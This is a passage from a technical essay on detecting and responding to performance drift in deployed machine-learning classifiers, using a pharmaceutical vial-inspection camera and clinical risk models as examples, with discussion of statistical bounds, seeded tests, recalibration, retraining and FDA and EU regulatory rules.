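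The second model therefore shortened the delay by about a fifth in the first experiment and an eighth in the second, a useful but modest improvement. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a total false-alarm risk of 25 percent. A factory that has to stop the line after an alarm would want a much lower risk, and its alarms would then come later.

On the vial line, a second model would use the same photographs as the first. If a reflection hides a crack, both models are likely to miss it, and only a true label can correct the performance estimate. The unlabelled images would then add little to that estimate, because very few of the labelled vials would be misses.

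### How many labels rare errors require

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest margin for U, using only the number of cases n and the accepted probability of error δ:

margin = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

With 5,000 labelled cases and 97.5 percent confidence, δ is 0.025 and the margin is 1.9 percentage points. That may be adequate for a model that is wrong 10 percent of the time. But the vial model's misses make up only 0.002 percent of all vials, so the margin is almost a thousand times that rate. Reducing the margin to 0.002 percentage points would take 4.6 billion labelled vials, or 126 years of production.

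The formula is so conservative because it allows for the most variable losses possible. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that adapt to the actual variation, which detected harm earlier in their simulations. But these bounds cannot remove the problem. If the team rechecks 5,000 accepted vials and finds no defect, even an exact calculation can only show that the rate is at most 0.07 percent at the same confidence, which would still allow 73 misses a day.

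The choice of loss matters more than the choice of bound. Extra misses barely change the overall error rate, just as they barely change accuracy, but among defective vials alone, four extra misses a day raise the miss rate from 2 to 6 percent. With 100 misses among 5,000 defective vials, the Hoeffding upper bound on the miss rate is 3.9 percent and an exact bound is about 2.4 percent, so the team can detect a rise to 6 percent with either. But to measure this rate, the team needs a steady supply of vials that it knows to be defective.

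### Rechecking accepted vials and seeding known defects

The most direct way to find missed defects is to recheck a random sample of accepted vials with a better method, such as a microscope and a leak test. If sensitivity falls to 94 percent, six of about 98,900 accepted vials are defective. Rechecking 1,000 a day then finds a missed defect about once every 16 days, compared with once every 49 days at 98 percent.

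It takes a long time to tell these two rates apart. Over 100 days, the team would expect about two finds at the old sensitivity and six at the new one. If the team raises an alarm at six or more finds, the risk of a false alarm is about 2 percent, but the chance of detecting the fall in sensitivity is only 55 percent. If sensitivity has fallen, about 400 extra defective vials will have gone to packing by the end of the 100 days.

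The team can also recheck the accepted vials with the highest scores. Dolin and colleagues similarly suggest collecting labels where the model is least certain. If half of the missed vials are among the 1,000 highest-scoring accepted ones, the team would find three a day after the fall, instead of one, by rechecking those. This would miss any cracks that the model scores near zero, so the team should still choose some vials at random.

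A seeded test is much faster. The team sends vials it knows are defective through the line and counts how many the model accepts. With 200 of these vials a day, the model would miss an average of 4 at 98 percent sensitivity and 12 at 94 percent. An alarm set at 11 misses a day would go off falsely about once in 400 days. It would have a 66 percent chance of detecting the drop to 94 percent on the first day and an 88 percent chance of detecting it within two days.

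These figures assume that the team draws the 200 vials at random each day from a large library. It cannot use new ones every day, since the whole line produces only 100 defective vials a day. If it always uses the same 200, the static model will miss nearly the same four each time. A fifth miss is a sensitive sign that the lamp or camera has changed, but it is little evidence of how the model performs on other vials. Seeds also pick up scratches from handling, which may make them easier to detect. The factory has to get every seed back, including the 4 to 12 a day that the model accepts. It could run the seeds with the exit to packing closed. A mark on the glass would make them easier to find, but it has to be out of the camera's view so it cannot affect the score.

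A seeded test gives no information about defects that are not in the library. If the needles start to shed a new kind of metal particle, or a supplier delivers greener glass, the old seeds will give the same results as before. The same happens when more of the shallow scratches go through the glass. In that example, the real sensitivity falls to 94 percent while the seeded test still shows about four misses. The proofs by Podkopaev and Ramdas and by Zhang and colleagues do not apply to production here, because the seeds do not come from the live stream of vials. The team can use the seeds to detect equipment problems within days, but only the slow recheck of accepted vials can uncover an unknown kind of defect.

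### Labels that the model itself has changed

A label can also be misleading because people acted on the model's output. Suppose a hospital uses a model to warn clinicians about sepsis, and it flags 100 of 1,000 patients. The clinicians treat these patients early and prevent 30 cases.

| | Patients with a warning | Patients without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 100 | 900 |
| Would develop sepsis without early treatment | 50 | 10 |
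| Do develop sepsis | 20 | 10 |

The model warned about 50 of the 60 patients who were going to develop sepsis, a sensitivity of 83 percent. The hospital's records show only 30 cases, 20 of them with a warning, so the measured sensitivity is 67 percent, and the measured precision is 20 percent instead of 50. Measured performance falls as clinicians prevent more of the cases the model warns about. A sequential monitor could therefore raise an alarm about a drop in performance on the recorded labels when the model has not become worse. Retraining the model on these records would teach it that the patients it warned about were at low risk.

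The distortion can also make a model look better than it is, as in the sepsis studies described earlier, where an alert could prompt the orders that counted as evidence of sepsis.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, quote a workshop participant who asked how closer links between monitoring and intervention affect the monitoring of drift, but they do not offer an answer. One option is to judge the model by something that treatment cannot change, such as a blood sample taken at the moment of the warning. Another is to hide the warnings for a random group of patients, which gives labels unaffected by the warnings but is hard to justify once the hospital believes they save lives. The hospital can also compare treated patients with similar untreated ones, if its records include clinicians' reasons for treating.

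This is less of a problem on the vial line, because rejecting a vial does not normally change whether it was cracked. However, a good vial can crack when it falls into the reject bin. If this happened to ten good vials a day, the inspector would count 108 defects instead of 98, and the model would seem more precise than it is. Knowing the model's decision may also influence the inspector's judgement, so whoever rechecks the vials should not be told what it was.

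### Proposals and missing standards

Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring in medicine should consist of formal statistical tests with stated error rates. They describe current practice as sporadic and reactive, and cite a 2024 review in which only 9 percent of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. In their scheme, the hospital first tests whether the data have changed. If they have, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than a set amount, then looks for the affected patient groups and collects labels for them.

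One of their tests checks how correct and incorrect answers are distributed over the inputs, rather than the average. On the vial line, this could reveal that the model had become worse at finding neck cracks and better at finding particles, even if its overall sensitivity was still 98 percent. Where true labels are scarce, they suggest surrogates, such as hospital readmission within 30 days instead of 90, but warn that the link between a surrogate and the real outcome can weaken over time.

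The case for stated error rates is convincing, but under the proposed tests, performance counts as acceptable unless the data show otherwise, which is the wrong default for a safety-critical system. Dolin and colleagues consider one of the tests particularly useful for demonstrating that performance has been sustained, but a test of this form cannot demonstrate that. If the vial team rechecks 1,000 accepted vials and finds no defect, performance still counts as acceptable, although the result is compatible with about 300 misses a day.

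The team can presume that the model is not good enough unless regular evidence shows that it is, as it did in the acceptance test. Too little data would then count against the model instead of in its favour. With 1,400 seeded vials a week, 55 or fewer misses would support a sensitivity of at least 95 percent, and a model that still catches 98 percent would miss about 28. This check covers only the kinds of defect in the library.

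There is no recognised standard for choosing among these methods. NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It describes validated methods for monitoring as "nascent" and lists missing labels, undetected drift and the lack of trusted guidelines among the main obstacles. Some participants said it was often unclear what to monitor.

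The report mainly concerns generative AI, and it collects opinions without measuring how common each problem is. Sound techniques also exist for a classifier with enough labels, such as those of Podkopaev and Ramdas and those of Zhang and colleagues. There is still no agreement on how large a fall in performance should raise an alarm, how many labels to collect or how long a delay is tolerable. Workshop participants asked for set thresholds that would trigger a review. Until a standard provides them, the vial team has to choose its own, such as 11 misses among 200 seeded vials, and write down the reasons before the model goes into use.

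## Responding to an alarm and changing a validated model

Suppose the vial model misses 12 of the 200 seeded vials one morning, when the alarm level is 11. This may be one of the rare false alarms, but a good result on another 200 seeded vials should not cancel it, because a model whose sensitivity has fallen to 94 percent would stay below the alarm level about a third of the time. The team therefore has to protect patients before it knows what caused the alarm.

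### Making the process safe

The cheapest first step is to hold all accepted vials in the factory, which costs little more than storage unless hospitals are waiting for the medicine. The team then has to decide whether the line can keep running.

Operators can sometimes switch a model off. Guan and colleagues mention that the University of Michigan Hospital did this with a sepsis alert in April 2020, after a change in its patients caused spurious warnings. Doctors and nurses continued to care for the patients without the alert. On the vial line, only the model inspects the vials, so switching it off means stopping production or inspecting by hand. At ten seconds a vial, inspecting a day's output would take about 278 hours, or 35 people working eight-hour shifts, and few factories that have bought a camera still have that many trained inspectors.

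A smaller team can check the most doubtful vials. If half of the missed vials are among the 1,000 accepted vials with the highest scores, as in the earlier example, one inspector could find three of the six daily misses in under three hours.

The team can also lower the threshold. Suppose a dirty lens has lowered the scores of all defective vials by a similar amount, and the scores follow the two bell curves described earlier. A lower threshold can then let the model catch 98 percent of defective vials again, but the number of good vials wrongly rejected rises from 999 to about 3,400 a day. If a reflection now hides some cracks completely, however, those vials score near zero and no usable threshold will catch them. The team should choose and test the lower threshold before the model goes into use, because there won't be enough time or data to do so during an alarm.

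### Finding the cause

On the vial line, three checks narrow down the cause:

1. An engineer runs stored images from the acceptance test through the model on the line. A static model must give exactly the same scores as before. If it doesn't, the parameters or the surrounding software have changed, perhaps because an update now compresses the images.
2. The engineer photographs the library of known defective vials again. If the same vials score lower than in their old photographs, the likely cause is the lamp, the lens or the position of the camera.
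3. If both checks find no change, the team looks at the vials on the line, starting with the delivery records and any recent change to the process. A second inspector also checks whether the labels are right.

An alarm from the seeds can come from either of the first two causes, from damaged seeds, or from an unlucky draw, but not from new glass. An alarm from rechecking accepted vials can have any of these causes except those specific to seeds.

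Hospitals have no fixed set of patients to photograph again, so they have to investigate drift using records. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* examines a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate patients' risk. The researchers compared how common each input was in the first and last years of a period, and picked out inputs that had changed markedly or had a large effect on the score. They then retrained the model without those inputs and measured how much drift remained. If most of the drift disappears, the inputs were probably involved. Removing them may still be a poor remedy, since a model with less information may drift less only because it was worse to begin with.

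The cause may also be human behavior. Guan and colleagues describe a pneumonia risk model that failed at a new hospital. A diagram of causes and effects linked the failure to different rules for admitting patients to intensive care, so cleaning up the data would not have helped.

### Estimating the harm already done

The alarm does not show when the model got worse. If sensitivity fell suddenly to 94 percent, the seeded test had only about a 4 percent chance of missing it three days in a row. Holding the vials from the day of the alarm and the three days before it would therefore cover most falls of this size. A smaller fall may have begun much earlier, because at 96 percent sensitivity the test has about an 18 percent chance of raising an alarm on any one day.

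Over four days at 94 percent, 24 defective vials get past the camera, 16 more than usual. If one in a hundred injures a patient, there is about a one in five chance that somebody will be hurt. If the vials are still in the warehouse, the factory can clean the lens and run them past the camera again. That should catch the 16 extra defective vials, but probably not the other eight, which the model would have missed even with a clean lens.

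The factory has to decide whether to recall vials it has already shipped. If the fault was in the software, the team can narrow the search by running the saved photographs through the corrected program to see which vials should have been rejected. The photographs are less useful if the lens was dirty, because the dirt affected them too.

### Choosing a remedy

*Learning from drops*, a paper on models for cancer blood tests, sensibly recommends matching the size of the update to the type of deterioration and the amount of new data. If the model still ranks cases well but its probabilities are off, recalibration may be enough. If the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed substantially, developers may have to refit the model. The table adds three remedies that leave the model's parameters unchanged or replace them with tested ones.

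| Remedy | When it fits | New labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Equipment or software around the model has changed | A seeded test to confirm that performance is back |
| Recalibration | The ranking is still good but the probabilities are wrong | Roughly 100 to 200 of the rarer cases, for a simple correction |
| Retraining | The model can no longer tell defective cases from good ones | Hundreds or thousands of rare cases, plus a fresh test set |
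| Rollback to the previous version | The last update made the model worse | Little, if the old version's test results still apply |
| Retirement | No affordable remedy meets the pass mark | None |

Repair comes first because it can restore the conditions in which the team tested the model. If the team retrained the vial model on images taken through a dirty lens, the new model would be wrong again as soon as somebody cleaned the lens.

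Recalibration is less useful on the vial line than in a clinic, where a doctor who tells a patient that her risk is 10 percent needs that number to be right. On the vial line, recalibration changes the probabilities but keeps the vials in the same order, so it affects decisions only in the way that moving the threshold would.

A rollback is quick only if the company has kept the old parameters together with their threshold, image processing and calibration curve. It works only if the update caused the problem. It doesn't help when greener glass arrives, because the previous version wasn't trained on greener glass either.

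### How much data an update needs

In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) compared recalibration with refitting for different numbers of labels. Their score uses 14 survey questions to estimate whether a US high school student has attempted suicide in the past year. They fitted it to the 2015 survey, froze it and applied it to four later surveys. The ROC area stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but the score overestimated the average risk in three of the four surveys.

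The simplest remedy, intercept recalibration, adds one number to the logarithm of the odds:

corrected ln(odds) = original ln(odds) + a

For 2017, the intercept correction a was about −0.27, which turns an estimated risk of 10 percent into 7.8 percent. Refitting re-estimates every coefficient and needs much more data. With 250 labelled students, typically including only 19 to 27 who reported an attempt, refitting lowered the ROC area by about 0.04, and intercept recalibration did better than refitting in all 50 repetitions in every survey. With 1,000 students, intercept recalibration gave close calibration in 76 to 88 percent of repetitions, compared with 22 to 70 percent for refitting. With 2,000 students, intercept recalibration did so in at least 92 percent.

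The number of attempts matters more here than the number of students. There were about 100 attempts among a thousand students, but a thousand vials from the line contain only one defect on average. The factory would have to examine a whole day's output by a better method to collect 100 defects without relying on the model. Ma and colleagues also warn that their figures apply to this score and these surveys.

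Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, found a similar pattern in 10,948 US lung transplant patients. They updated a model of one-year mortality every quarter from 2010 to 2015, using either the latest quarter alone or the latest eight. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope near 0 means that differences in predicted risk correspond to almost no difference in mortality.

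| Strategy | ROC area, one quarter | ROC area, eight quarters | Calibration slope, one quarter | Calibration slope, eight quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.603 | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Recalibrate intercept | 0.605 | 0.608 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Recalibrate intercept and slope | 0.601 | 0.607 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Refit | 0.570 | 0.602 | 0.02 | 0.76 |

Refitting estimated 15 parameters from about 60 deaths a quarter. One quarter provided only about four deaths per parameter, so the poor result with one quarter is unsurprising. With eight quarters, refitting did about as well as recalibration, but no better.

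The study makes updating look easier than it is. The researchers updated the model with one quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's, but one-year survival isn't known until a year after the transplant. A real update would have needed data at least a year old. The model also ranked patients poorly to begin with, so the study offers little guidance on updating a good one.

Retraining can be worthwhile when labels arrive quickly and in large numbers. An emergency department, for example, learns within hours whether it has admitted a child. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports that the ROC area of an unchanged model fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while its calibration error nearly quadrupled. With weekly retraining, the ROC area in 2024 was 0.838. Recalibration could not have prevented the fall in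 ROC area. Monthly retraining did about as well as weekly retraining, which matters if someone has to test each new version.

### When to update

*MLHOps* (2023), a guide to running models in healthcare, distinguishes between updating a model on a fixed schedule, after a significant change in the data, and on request. Most of the evidence favours updating only when there is a reason to.

Ma and colleagues' score needed no correction in the 2021 survey, and updating it with few labels only added random error. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (2023) reports the same result in a simulation with a constant event rate. When the rate rose or fell, the unchanged model's calibration steadily worsened.

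Updating only after drift also saves work. *On the Model Update Strategies for Supervised Learning in AIOps Solutions* (2023) compared the approaches on models that help run computer systems, using data from Google and the storage company Backblaze. One drift detector reduced the number of retrainings by 77 to 85 percent on the Google data and by 65 to 82 percent on the Backblaze data, and the models performed about as well as they did with regular retraining.

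*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* found that, in hospital data, updating a model after detected shifts worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. It reports a gain of 0.44 in ROC area over an unchanged model during the COVID-19 pandemic. The direction of this result is more credible than its size, which is hard to believe. Since the ROC area cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model would have needed an area of 0.56 or less, barely better than guessing.

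Updating less often is even more valuable for a safety-critical model. Each new version of the vial model needs a fresh test set, with at least 472 defective vials to prove a minimum sensitivity for all eight defect types. Weekly retraining would use about 24,500 defective vials a year, two thirds of those the line produces.

### How retraining brings the earlier problems back

Suppose greener glass has made the model unreliable, and the team retrains it on last month's images. The new model could overfit, because those images show at most 3,000 defective vials, all from one month's lamps and machine faults. If the labels come only from the reject bin, the defective vials that the old model missed will also be labelled as good, and the new model would learn to accept them.

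A short window of data can contain few or no examples of rare cases. Badly seated stoppers, at 1 percent of defects, would appear about 30 times in a month, and vials that mist over after the annual shutdown would appear in only one month of the year.

A network that continues training on new data can lose earlier skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Guan and colleagues list three common precautions: mixing old examples into the new data, penalising large changes to the parameters and freezing some of them. They also describe a study of hospital records in which retraining on the full history was more robust than repeated updates on recent data, which could raise the false positive rate even when the ROC area looked stable.

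But keeping all the old data only makes sense if the old labels are still correct. If the company has decided to count shallower scratches as critical, thousands of old images are labeled under the previous rule, and a model trained on them would learn that rule. Inspectors would have to label them again.

The team should list every vial that the two versions classify differently, because versions with the same overall sensitivity can miss different defective vials. Suppose each version misses 10 of 500 defective vials, with no overlap between the two sets. Both have a sensitivity of 98 percent, but the new version lets through ten vials that the old one would have stopped. This would also undermine the evidence for the leak test behind the camera, because the team measured that test on vials that the old version had missed. The team should therefore repeat the leak test on the new misses.

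Testing each new version on the old sealed test set would bring back the problem of repeated attempts. One way to limit this is to reserve the sealed set for versions that have already done well on tuning data and in a trial alongside the current model. During the trial, the current model stays in use and the new version's decisions are only recorded, so the new version's failures do not harm patients.

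### What regulators require

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can get permission for future updates at the same time as for the device itself. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how. The agency published a draft in April 2023 and the first final version on 4 December 2024. According to the National Law Review, the current final version dates from 18 August 2025.

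The plan has three parts, shown here for an invented sepsis model:

| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of Modifications | The specific changes that the manufacturer plans | Retrain once a year on recent patients, with the same inputs |
| Modification Protocol | How it will develop, test and introduce them, with pass marks | Test on new patients from every hospital, and release only if each one meets the minimum sensitivity |
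| Impact Assessment | Benefits, risks and ways of reducing the risks | The new version may warn later on small wards, so keep the old one ready |

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application. The transcript in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024) shows that the December 2024 version of the guidance also covers changes that software makes automatically. The guidance also helps protect against gradual decline. Some manufacturers get clearance by showing that their device is equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, they must compare theirs with the older device as it was before any changes under the plan.

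For drug manufacturing in Europe, the PIC/S draft has five short clauses on models in operation. They require the manufacturer to put the model, the system around it and the whole process under change control. After any change, including one to the physical objects that the model inspects, someone has to decide whether to retest the model and justify a decision not to. A change of glass supplier would therefore require an assessment before the first delivery, even if the model stayed the same.

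The manufacturer also needs a way to detect unauthorised changes, such as comparing the parameter file's digital fingerprint with the approved one. Its regular monitoring has to include defined metrics for input drift. If the manufacturer relied on a person's final decision to justify less testing, it keeps records of that person's work and may need to have every output checked.

These clauses are sound, but the draft leaves open the difficult choices of alarm levels, monitoring intervals and what to do after an alarm. The general manufacturing rules on deviations and recalls would still apply.

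The EU's AI Act covers many industries. Under Article 72, a company that supplies a high-risk system must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Organisations that use the system must also monitor it, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The vial model would probably not count as high-risk, because medicines law is not among the product laws that the Act lists.

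ETSI, a European standards body, has published TS 104 008, a specification for continuous auditing. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* explains that a company first translates its legal and other obligations into measurable limits. Software then gathers evidence, such as logs and test results, compares it with the limits and updates the system's conformity status. A new cycle starts on schedule or after an event such as a model update, drift or an anomaly. The company can judge the results itself or give an outside auditor access, and a named person is responsible for each risk.

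This would keep the paperwork up to date, which periodic audits often fail to do. But software can only assess what somebody has measured. People with microscopes and leak testers count the cracked vials in packing, and a system that receives only image statistics could report conformity while patients were at risk.

In September 2026, the UK government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on medical AI. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) lists recommendations for staged authorisation of new models, continuous monitoring after release, more openness about performance and stronger enforcement powers. The third phase of AI Airlock, the medicines regulator's test programme, will concentrate on monitoring and later changes to models. The recommendations still have to become detailed rules.

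### The dispute over static and adaptive models

The European draft excludes adaptive models from critical manufacturing steps. The main argument for this is that a test result covers only the parameters the model had when it was tested, and an adaptive model's parameters change during use. An investigator may also be unable to reconstruct why an adaptive model accepted a particular vial.

However, a model's performance can change even when its parameters are frozen, as it did in the emergency department. Critics can fairly say that a rule against adaptation may leave an outdated model in use. The draft does allow a drug maker to train a new version, test it, freeze it and replace the old one under change control. The disagreement is over whether a model may change without a person first approving each new version.

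The FDA's approach is closer to the European draft than it may seem. A manufacturer can let software make changes automatically, but only changes that the plan describes, using methods and pass marks fixed in advance. Similarly, under Article 43 of the AI Act, if the supplier of a learning system specified changes at the first assessment, those changes do not count as a substantial modification. The manufacturing rules could therefore draw on European law as well as on the FDA's approach.

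A plan agreed in advance covers only the changes that were foreseen. It can easily include yearly retraining, but not a second camera needed for a new kind of metal particle. For the camera, the manufacturer would have to submit an ordinary application when it most needed a quick change.

There is some evidence that automatic updating can be safe. *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (2021), which the FDA funded, supports continual revision with performance guarantees when drift is a concern. The method applies to risk models with a modest number of coefficients and depends on a flow of recorded outcomes. An image network with millions of parameters meets neither condition if almost none of its misses are reported back.

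In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, an opinion article for the drug industry, Drapeau (2026) argues more broadly for flexibility. He points out that manufacturers already control variable processes and variable people by defining tasks, checking competence and reassessing it when conditions change. In his view, companies should show that a particular person using a particular version of a system can do a particular task well. He is mainly concerned with generative models, and recognises that a supplier may change such a model without the drug maker being able to see it.

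The comparison with people works badly on the vial line. Nobody can check 98,900 accepted vials a day, and one bad update would affect every vial, while one tired inspector affects only some. The comparison is reasonable for a task such as summarising old incident reports, where someone can read each summary.

For its June 2026 workshop, EMA asked experts how to validate adaptive models and how safeguards can remain effective when the model behind them changes. On the vial line, a model that changed every hour would change again before the line produced enough defects to test it. Even the smallest useful test, 59 defective vials without a miss, uses more than half a day's defects and supports only 95 percent sensitivity.

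The case for adapting a model is stronger when correct answers arrive within hours and a single error does little harm, as in forecasting how many beds an emergency department will need. Software could recalibrate such a model every week within fixed limits and restore the last approved version if forecast error grew.
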